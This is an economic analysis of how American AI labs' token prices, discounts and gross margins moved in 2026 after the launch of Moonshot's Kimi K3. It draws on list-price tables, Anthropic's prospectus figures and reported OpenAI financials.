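A customer who stays with an American lab can still use a Chinese model to negotiate a lower price. The most the customer will pay is the Chinese model's price, plus the extra value of the American model, plus the cost of switching.

Suppose Claude's work is worth $2 million a year to a company and costs Anthropic $400,000 to provide. With no alternative, the company would pay up to $2 million. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and split the $1.6 million gain evenly, they agree on a price of $1.2 million.

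Suppose K3 could do work worth $1.8 million for $300,000, and switching would cost $200,000. The company would then pay Anthropic at most $700,000: K3's $300,000 price, plus $200,000 for Claude's extra value and $200,000 for the avoided cost of switching. A price halfway between that limit and Anthropic's $400,000 cost is $550,000. Anthropic keeps the customer and Moonshot makes no sale, but Anthropic's revenue from the customer falls by more than half.

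Obstacles to switching weaken this threat. If legal review and integration raised the switching cost to $600,000, the agreed price would be $750,000. If the company's rules banned Chinese models, K3 would have no effect on the price. The alternative could also be a cheaper American model, which would raise fewer security and legal questions.

Small customers usually pay list prices, so bargaining matters mostly for large contracts, whose terms are rarely public. But because so much of the labs' revenue comes from a few heavy users, discounts for them could lower average prices considerably before any list price changed.

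Ramp would expect broad price cuts if the American labs were losing many customers, but it had not seen them when it published its June data. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced cuts, although only 6.4% of the businesses paying for AI used model-serving platforms. Prices fell without a large loss of customers, as expected under Patience's version of the argument, but competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could also have caused the cuts.

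## How US labs' prices moved after K3

In the five weeks after K3's launch, OpenAI cut the prices of three existing models. Anthropic made no such cuts but later released cheaper models, and Google's top price rose. Competition among the American labs explains most of these changes at least as well as K3 does.

### List prices from late 2025 to December 2026

If a lab cuts the price of an existing model, it earns less on every token its customers were already buying. If it releases a better model at the old price, customers get more for their money and the lab earns the same per token. A new, cheaper model reduces the lab's revenue only when customers switch to it from one of the lab's more expensive models.

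Prices below are per million tokens. Most come from the companies' launch posts and three price lists: Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's June prices, and Google's June price is from CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing* (2026). The dates of some autumn releases come from CloudZero, Yotta Labs (2026) and claudefa.st (2026).

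| Date | Model | Input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | New model, two-thirds cheaper than Opus 4.1 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | New model at twice GPT-5.4's price |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | Better model, old price |
| June | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | Google's top price before K3 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | New, more expensive tier |
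| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | Better model, old price |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15.00 | New cheaper tier |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | New cheaper tier |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | Better model, old price |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $12.00 | Cut of 20% |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | Cut of 80% |
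| 21 Aug | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | Promotional cut of 20% and 33% |
| 1 Sept | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | Better model, old price |
| 3 Sept | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | New, more expensive tier |
| 22 Sept | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | New model at half the old Sol's price |
| 22 Sept | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | New model at half the old Luna's price or less |
| By early Nov | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | New model, 20% cheaper |
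| 9 Nov | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | New model, 20% cheaper |
| By mid-Nov | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | New model, 90% cheaper for short prompts |
| 18 Nov | Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | New model, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's price |
| By late Nov | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | New model, 20% cheaper |
| 1 Dec | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | End of a half-price promotion |

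Anthropic also seems to have dropped a planned price increase. It launched Sonnet 5, its mid-tier model, at an introductory price of $2 and $10, which it said would last until 31 August. The price was then to rise to $3 and $15, the figures usually quoted in comparisons with K3. In July, though, Sonnet 5 cost a third less per token than K3. Anthropic was apparently still charging the introductory price in November, judging by the cache fees on its price list. By then Sonnet 5.5 also cost $2 and $10, and few customers would have paid more for the older model.

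### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as coming close to Fable 5's intelligence at half the price, and lists it at $5 and $25, the same as Opus 4.8. Axios's statement that K3, at $3 and $15, cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship also implies that the flagship cost $5 and $25. Anthropic had charged this much for its Opus models since November 2025, when it announced the price in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* reports that the price had been $15 and $75.

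Opus 5 therefore offered more capability at an unchanged price. Customers who moved from Opus 4.8 may even have paid more. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Opus 5 cost about $2.04 per task, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8. But Anthropic reports that on one coding benchmark, Opus 5 cost less per task than Opus 4.8 and more than doubled its score. Customers who moved down from Fable 5 did save money, so the release could reduce Anthropic's revenue without a cut in list prices.

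Anthropic can't have built Opus 5 in response to K3, because training and testing a model takes far longer than the eight days between the two releases. Axios named Opus 5 as a coming release on 17 July, the day after K3's launch. K3 could have led Anthropic to bring the release date forward or drop a plan to charge more. The Decoder interpreted the release as a response to pricing pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese models.

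### The GPT-5.6 cuts

On 30 July, OpenAI reportedly cut the prices of its two cheaper models, Terra by 20% and Luna by 80%. It kept the price of Sol, the model closest to K3 in ability, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that price cuts often come months after a launch, but these came after three weeks.

OpenAI attributed the change to efficiency. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol had rewritten some of the low-level programs that run on the chips, which helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments that raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. Willison (2026) quotes a companion post explaining that chips sit idle while data moves or other operations finish, and that Sol found work they could do in advance, skip or do in parallel.

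If the two gains are separate and apply to all serving costs, they lower those costs by about 30% (0.8 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70), which would cover Terra's 20% price cut. To cover Luna's 80% cut without reducing the gross margin, OpenAI would have needed to serve Luna at a fifth of the previous cost. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, so it may have had other savings on Luna, but the gains it quantified don't explain why one model's price fell 80% and another's didn't change.

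Efficiency gains also don't reach customers automatically. OpenAI doubled its flagship price in April, when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4. The blog post *OpenAI Doubles the Price, Cuts Own Costs 35x* claims that new Nvidia hardware was then making tokens about 35 times cheaper to serve. Even if that figure is much too high, OpenAI kept the savings in April and passed some on in July, so lower costs alone don't explain the July price cut.

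Competition is a likely reason for Luna's price cut. An 80% cut would bring its cost per task from 21 cents to about 4, close to the 2.8 cents of DeepSeek's new V4 Flash, a model of similar ability. OpenAI can't have been reacting to V4 Flash's results, because it announced the cut a day before the date in that model's name, but DeepSeek was already known for very low prices. K3 was a more distant rival, since its input price was three times Luna's even before the cut.

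AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol's price also fell, to $4 and $20, on 21 August. This lowers the cost of the coding job used earlier from $3.10 to $2.32. If Sol's measured cost per task fell by the same proportion, it went from $1.04 to about 78 cents, compared with 94 cents for K3. K3 would then have lost its price advantage over OpenAI for customers paying Moonshot's list price, and Sol also scored higher than K3.

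OpenAI called the August price a promotion. It promised the price until at least 21 November in *GPT-5.6 Sol*, and later extended it to 30 November. By then the promotion hardly mattered, because GPT-6 Sol had cost half as much since September.

### Prices at the top

The price of the best models held for nearly four months after K3, then fell by a fifth. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's prices of $10 and $50 on 1 September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same prices two days later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announced the first reduction, to $8 and $40, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same.

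OpenAI now charges $8 for input to its flagship, 60% more than the $5 it charged when K3 appeared. The price was $2.50 in early April and reached $10 in September before falling to $8. Customers are paying for a much better model, but a lab under heavy price pressure would have had trouble introducing a more expensive tier seven weeks after K3.

The cost of using Anthropic's top models fell by more than their list prices. Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% with Fable 5.1, from $1.00 to $0.25, and charges $0.20 for Fable 5.2. Because the coding job uses mostly cached input, its cost fell from $5.80 on Fable 5 to $4.45 on Fable 5.1 and $3.56 on Fable 5.2. The job costs $2.89 more on Fable 5.2 than on the cheapest K3 host. With a standard cache price, the difference would be $3.97.

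The next table gives the cost of the same job at list prices, excluding fees for storing input and assuming every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Product line | Mid-July 2026 | Early December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's top model | Fable 5: $5.80 | Fable 5.2: $3.56 | −39% |
| OpenAI's top model | GPT-5.6 Sol: $3.10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $3.92 | +26% |
| Google's top price | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $1.24 | Gemini 4 Carbon: $1.96 | +58% |
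| Claude Opus | Opus 4.8: $2.90 | Opus 5.5: $1.96 | −32% |
| OpenAI's Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: $3.10 | GPT-6.2 Sol: $0.98 | −68% |
| OpenAI's Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna: $0.62 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.06 | −91% |
| Moonshot's top model | K3: $1.74 | K3.1 Pro: $1.16 | −33% |

Prices fell most where many companies sell similar products, but the labs have also added ways to charge more. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra in an "Ultrafast" mode at three times the standard price, or $24 and $120, and plans to double that price in March 2027. GPT-6 Cyber, a security model for vetted customers, costs $20 and $100, twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may charge this premium partly because open-weight models are furthest behind in security, though Anthropic charges no such premium for its own restricted model, Mythos 5.2.

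### Subscriptions and usage limits

OpenAI did not change its subscription prices in July or August, but it reduced the number of credits that Terra and Luna use, so subscribers could do more work for the same price. Luna's credit use fell in proportion to its price, so a subscriber who used only Luna could do five times as much. In August OpenAI began extending the Sol price cut to credits on eligible plans, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model*.

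Anthropic may have reacted fastest to K3. According to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, it had planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge for it by use. TMTPost reports that Anthropic dropped this plan the day after K3's launch, kept Fable 5 in its subscriptions permanently and gave users credits as compensation. The article, *月之暗面K3，撕裂全球AI溢价叙事* (roughly "Moonshot's K3 tears apart the global story of premium AI prices"), cites no source for the link to K3. The change can't have covered every plan, because a week later Anthropic described Opus 5 as the strongest model on Claude Pro. By November, it listed Fable 5.2 as available to Pro subscribers too.

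If TMTPost is right about the timing, the change in subscription terms is better evidence of a response to K3 than Opus 5 is, because a company can change its terms overnight, while training a new model takes longer than a week.

### Google's prices

Google's best general model in June, Gemini 3.1 Pro, already cost less per token than K3 would. Google has since moved upmarket with Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon. It introduced them at $2 and $10 by refunding half of what customers spent, and scheduled the full price of $4 and $20 for 1 December. Its newest Flash models, a cheaper range, are also half price until the end of the year.

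Gemini 4 Neon costs $3 and $15, the same as Moonshot charges for K3, but its cached input costs half as much. The coding job costs $1.47 on Neon, $1.74 on K3 and $1.16 on K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis reported in November that Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Neon's list price is a quarter below Opus 5.5's, so to halve the cost per task it must also have used about a third fewer tokens.

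Neon therefore puts direct pressure on Anthropic's coding business, even among buyers who avoid Chinese models.

### What caused the cuts

The price of a given level of ability was falling quickly long before K3. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score became between 9 and 900 times cheaper each year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. If the price falls by a factor of *F* each year, the share of it left after *t* days is:

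*F*^(−*t*/365)

Opus 5 came out 45 days after Fable 5, scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index, and cost 26% less per task. A price that falls ninefold a year drops 24% in 45 days, and one that falls fiftyfold drops 38%. The decline was therefore near the slow end of the range Epoch AI had measured, and can be explained without K3.

Luna's cut looks much too fast by the same standard, since even the 900-fold rate lowers prices by only about a third in three weeks. But Luna may have been expensive to begin with. OpenAI says that, after the cut, Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a seventeenfold fall. At Luna's original price, the figure would have been about 30%, a fall of a little over threefold, which is slower than any of Epoch AI's trends. The cut brought Luna back within the range of those trends. However, OpenAI chose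 the comparison, and Epoch AI's older figures may not describe 2026 well.

Some American prices had been rising before K3, which is the strongest evidence that the trend changed around its release. OpenAI doubled its flagship price in April with GPT-5.5. Anthropic kept charging $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus, but the same text cost more to process on its newer models because they split it into more tokens. After K3, OpenAI cut prices three times in 36 days.

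But US labs' prices had started to fall before K3. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic cut the price of Opus's fast mode by two-thirds in May, to $10 and $50. On 11 June, five weeks before K3, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. Customers were also using up their AI budgets. Uber had already spent its whole budget for 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

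OpenAI's choice of which prices to cut isn't clear evidence that it was responding to K3 either. A lab worried about K3 would probably start with the model closest to it, which in July was Sol by ability or Terra by price. OpenAI instead made its deepest cut to Luna and didn't cut Sol's price for another three weeks. The August cut to Sol fits a response to K3 much better, since it probably took Sol's cost per task from just above K3's to below it. But OpenAI may also have made that cut because Opus 5 had overtaken Sol on the index by then, or because GPT-6 Astra was 13 days from launch and companies often discount a flagship they are about to replace.

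Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) instead describes the labs as fighting to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Its two examples are Luna and Opus 5, but only Luna's price fell. Chinese competition could plausibly have put pressure on Luna's price, but that pressure would have come more from DeepSeek than from Moonshot.

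By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had matched each other's prices almost exactly. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 and $40, and Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2 and $10. Anthropic's cheapest model had cost $1 and $5, but after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at 10 and 50 cents, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 at the same price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The two companies would be unlikely to agree to the cent on three tiers if they set prices mainly in response to Moonshot. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro also costs $2 and $10, but it appeared a month after OpenAI began charging that for GPT-6 Sol, so Moonshot matched OpenAI on that tier.

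When OpenAI cuts its standard prices, US government customers pay less too, even though they can't use Chinese models. They pay a flat 10% above the standard price for services approved under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud software. If OpenAI had cut prices only to keep customers from leaving for K3, it could have left them higher for the government. This is weak evidence that the cuts weren't a response to Chinese models, because OpenAI may prefer to keep one price list.

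## What lower prices do to gross margins

How much a price cut reduces a lab's gross margin depends on its serving costs. Outsiders had to guess at those costs until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows a gross margin of about 85% for the first half of the year, which leaves room for large price cuts. But after also paying for training, research and staff, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months.

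### The arithmetic of a price cut

For each token a lab sells:

gross margin = (price − serving cost) / price

Suppose a lab charges $10 for a million tokens that cost $4 to serve. It earns a gross profit of $6, a gross margin of 60%. If it cuts the price by 20% and the cost stays the same, it earns $4 on a price of $8, a margin of 50%, and must sell 1.5 times as many tokens to make the same gross profit. If it halves the original price, it earns $1 on $5, a margin of 20%, and needs six times the original volume.

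A lab that starts with Anthropic's margin has much more room:

| Price cut, cost unchanged | New margin, from 60% | Volume needed | New margin, from 85% | Volume needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1.5 times | 81% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 20% | 6 times | 70% | 2.4 times |
| 60% | 0% | – | 63% | 3.4 times |
| 80% | −100% | – | 25% | 17 times |

Now let the serving cost fall too. If the first lab halves both its price and its cost, it charges $5 for tokens that cost $2, and its margin is still 60%. In general, a lab with margin *m* that cuts its price by a fraction *d* while its cost falls by a fraction *k* ends up with:

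new margin = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *k*) / (1 − *d*)

The efficiency gains OpenAI announced in July total about 30% if they are additive. Gains of that size would raise a 60% gross margin to 65%, even after a 20% price cut like the one OpenAI made to Terra.

A lab's profits can fall even if its margin holds steady. The lab that halved its price and its cost makes $3 per million tokens instead of $6, so it has to sell twice as many tokens to earn as much as before.

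The early elasticity estimate of about 1.1 is a rough guide to whether volume will grow as much as Thompson expects. At that elasticity, a 20% price cut raises volume by about 28%. If serving costs per token stay the same, gross profit falls by 15% at the lab with a 60% margin and by only 2% at the lab with an 85% margin. The high-margin lab can afford to cut prices first, and its gross profit will rise if customers respond more strongly in the long run.

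### Anthropic's disclosed margin

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table uses figures from the amended prospectus of 2 November, mostly as summarised in *Anthropic* (2026) by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter compute figures are approximate because they come from subtracting later quarters from the total.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Adjusted operating margin |
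|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The compute column includes training as well as serving, so it doesn't measure gross margin, but it does show how quickly the business improved. In early 2025, Anthropic took in only about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026).

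Gross margin depends on a narrower item, cost of revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes this as the cost of the tokens Anthropic serves to customers, and puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion, which gives a gross margin of 85%, the figure in Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Cost of revenue had grown 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, which gives a gross margin of roughly 12%.

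Anthropic's gross margin rose by more than 70 percentage points in the year when cheap Chinese models became strong competitors. K3 came out two weeks after the period ended, so these figures don't include its effect.

Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%, lower than the reported figure. Total compute cost was 48% of revenue that quarter. Even if Anthropic had counted all of it, including training, as serving cost, the margin would have been about 52% before other direct costs. The same calculation gives 42% for the third quarter. The true margin for that quarter was probably much higher, but it can't be calculated from the published summaries, which give total compute cost but not cost of revenue.

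The 85% also depends on how Anthropic records sales made through cloud companies. Over two-fifths of its revenue comes from customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing what it pays each cloud company or earns through it. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and serving the customer costs $15. If Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the $20 as a selling expense, its gross margin is 85%. If it treats the $20 as a direct cost, the margin is 65%. Anthropic has the same cash left over either way, so comparing two labs' gross margins can mislead if they use different rules.

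### What price reductions cost Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the squeeze is Anthropic's estimate, in its amended prospectus, that "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The third quarter began on 1 July, so it includes K3's launch and the eleven weeks that followed.

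Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher usage and other changes must have added about $6.0 billion, ten times what the price reductions took away. With the same usage and no price reductions, revenue would have been $17.6 billion. Taking $600 million off that lowers an 85% gross margin to 84.5%.

The effect on operating profit was larger. Adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. Adding back the $600 million would raise the adjusted margin from 15% to nearly 18%, reversing most of the drop from 19% in the second quarter. This calculation overstates the effect of lower prices, because some customers would have used less at the old prices.

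Anthropic blames the fall in its operating margin mainly on compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term contracts, about half its compute bill, and that it says this capacity costs much more than capacity under multi-year deals. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, the same capacity on long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the adjusted margin would have been about 25%. The chip shortage that Thompson describes keeps Anthropic's prices high but also raises its costs.

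The $600 million is not broken down by competitor. It includes both discounts for large customers, the kind of bargaining Patience describes, and the effect of cheaper new models that Anthropic might have released anyway. OpenAI's price cuts in the same quarter are at least as likely a cause as K3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's growth to the quality of its models that summer, when users disliked several Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

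Kahn reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists being forced to reduce token prices as a risk. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) also notes a warning that strict American and European rules could help competitors elsewhere develop faster. Sacra names Moonshot and DeepSeek as sources of pressure on Anthropic's sales to developers, but this is Sacra's analysis, not a disclosure by Anthropic.

The fourth quarter should show a larger effect. Anthropic cut prices on its Opus and Fable models by 20% after September, so these accounts don't reflect the cuts.

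### Training and long contracts

A lab has to pay for training, research, sales and administration out of its gross profit. Most of Anthropic's compute falls outside cost of revenue. Its compute bill for the first half was $8.945 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports, so at least $6.5 billion went on something other than serving paying customers. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That exceeds the whole compute bill, so it probably includes researchers' pay.)

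These costs don't fall when prices do. The next table shows a lab with roughly the proportions of Anthropic's third quarter, assuming the 85% gross margin held. Each column starts from $100 of revenue at the old prices.

| | Old prices | 20% price cut, same volume | 20% price cut, 31% more volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $105 |
| Serving cost | $15 | $15 | $20 |
| Gross profit | $85 | $65 | $85 |
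| Gross margin | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Training, staff and other costs | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Operating profit | $15 | −$5 | $15 |

The price cut lowers the gross margin by only four percentage points but turns a profit into a loss. Judging by gross margin alone, an investor would think the company was healthy in all three columns. Falling prices can therefore hurt a lab badly without a collapse in gross margins, the fifth step of the argument.

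A lab in the middle column could restore its profit by training less. It would save money immediately but lose its lead over cheaper models some months later. Open-weight models are about three months behind on general ability, so a lab that stopped training would soon have little to justify its higher prices.

Anthropic can't easily cut its other large cost, future compute. As of the amended filing, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half falls due before 2031, and $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September, compared with the roughly $39 billion a year Anthropic was spending at its third-quarter rate. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, it would need about $120 billion of revenue over those twelve months. Sacra estimates its annualized revenue at the end of October at $80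 billion. The $120 billion is a high estimate, because some of the money will buy equipment that lasts for years.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the main spending contracts in the company's first filing were worth $630 billion at that point, and that 70% of them by value were non-cancellable. By contrast, customers' contracted future payments to Anthropic came to only $13.8 billion at the end of September, about two and a half months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

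This mismatch could make a price war worse. If a lab has rented chips for five years and demand turns out lower than it expected, it has to pay for the idle chips anyway. Serving one more customer then costs almost nothing extra, so the lab gains by selling tokens at any price above that, like an airline filling empty seats just before departure. If several labs are in that position at once, prices can drop well below the full cost of serving.

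In late 2026 Anthropic was buying expensive short-term capacity because customers wanted more than its long contracts could supply. If some of them had moved their routine work to K3, Anthropic could have dropped its most expensive capacity first, and its operating margin might have improved. Losing customers to Chinese models costs Anthropic much more once the cheaper long-term capacity arrives and has to be filled.

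Anthropic can wait some time for that. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before raising any money from the listing. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash in the first nine months of the year.

### OpenAI's leaked and reported figures

OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public and has not published its accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that OpenAI's 2025 financial statements leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. More recent numbers come from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers.

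| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion (disclosed) | $13.1 billion (leaked) |
| Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion (disclosed) | about $10 billion (reported) |
| Operating loss, third quarter 2026 | $0.6 billion (disclosed) | $13.5 billion (reported) |
| Gross margin, first half 2026 | about 85% (from disclosed figures) | not published |
| Annualized revenue, autumn 2026 | $80 billion in October (Sacra's estimate) | $50 billion in November (reported) |

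OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than its total revenue. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue.

OpenAI's loss in the third quarter of 2026 is too large for price competition to explain. If the company had charged 20% more for everything and kept every customer, it would have taken in about $2 billion more and still lost more than $11 billion.

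OpenAI's revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters but has since stalled. The company ended November with about the same annualized revenue as two months earlier, roughly 20% less than it had planned, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI calculates annualized revenue from its active subscriptions and a projection of recent usage, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the revenue in Anthropic's accounts.

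OpenAI halved the price of its Sol model in late September, which may help explain its weak growth in October. If the price elasticity of demand is about one, customers use enough extra tokens to keep revenue flat after a price cut, at least in the part of OpenAI's business that charges by the token. Insiders instead blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model on 17 November, too late to explain October's growth. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) (roughly "OpenAI is trapped in growth") describes testers who found the model nearly unusable for complex work, and also points to competition from Anthropic and Google.

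None of these reports gives Chinese models as a main cause. They may have contributed indirectly, if OpenAI cut prices partly because of them.

OpenAI needs outside money to continue on this path. Huxiu reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. Even the full $20 billion would last just over five months at the 2026 rate. OpenAI therefore can't sell below cost for long, and its lowest prices may be temporary unless its serving costs have fallen as far as it claims.

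### Which revenue is exposed

Customers who pay by the token can move their work most easily. They accounted for $26.3 billion, or 79%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the other 21%. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

The metered revenue most at risk comes from routine work, but Anthropic doesn't say how much that is. If it is a third of metered revenue, and Anthropic has to halve prices to keep that work, total revenue falls by 13%. With costs unchanged, the gross margin falls from 85% to 83%, but the adjusted operating margin falls from 15% to about 2%.

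Large customers have the most to gain from bargaining. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, but the top five together provided about 25%. Although their share fell to 21% in the third quarter, a 30% discount for those five would still have cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion that quarter, over two-fifths of its adjusted operating profit. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue.

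Customers were complaining about their bills before K3 appeared. In June a consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the head of the appliance company Mill called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's accounts don't show an exodus, however. It reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend, as a group, about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who left.

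Subscriptions are better protected, because few people compare the token prices behind a $20 monthly plan. But competition can still reduce their margins without changing the price. If a subscriber pays $20 and uses tokens that cost $8 to serve, the gross margin is 60%. If the lab doubles the usage allowance to match a rival and the subscriber uses all of it, the cost rises to $16 and the margin falls to 20%, the same as if the lab had halved its token price. OpenAI's more generous credits in July and Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5 in its subscriptions were changes of this kind, though lower serving costs may have covered some of the cost.

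OpenAI depends more on consumers. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users on 2 December. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $24 billion a year, nearly half of OpenAI's annualized revenue, though some plans cost more and others less. Advertising adds about $3 billion. A cheap model on OpenRouter doesn't directly threaten subscription or advertising revenue, because most consumers choose an app rather than a model.

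Enterprise contracts only partly protect Anthropic's margins from lower token prices. Its self-service enterprise plan charges at least $20 a month per employee, but bills usage on top at ordinary token prices. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year deals that offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a minimum spend. These deals protect future revenue from competition by K3's successors, but the discounts reduce Anthropic's margin today.

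Coding tools and other products help a lab keep its users, but they can also drive away customers who sell something similar. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Cursor has built its own models on Kimi for a similar reason. OpenAI had planned to stop supplying Cursor but dropped the plan, Huxiu reports, so it evidently still wants revenue from a competitor.

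### Companies that own the chips

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so their serving costs include their suppliers' profit. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and sells both computing and models.

Suppose processing some amount of text costs the owner of the chips $6, and the owner rents them to a lab for $10. If the lab sells the resulting tokens for $25, its gross margin is 60%. Google, which runs its own model on its own chips, has a margin of 76% at the same price. If competition pushes the price down to $10, the lab's margin falls to zero and Google's falls to 40%.

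Google's advantage is smaller while chips are scarce, because it could earn as much by renting its chips to someone else as by selling tokens at $10. If it sold tokens for less, it would earn less than it could from renting. The advantage becomes important when the supply of chips exceeds demand, which is also when token prices would fall the most.

Google also profits from its rival Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud and leases Google's chips through Broadcom. Google owns part of Anthropic as well. If cheap models take customers from Anthropic, Google loses some of this income in the long run, but it can sell computing to the companies that host those models instead. A lab that sells only models doesn't have this second source of income.

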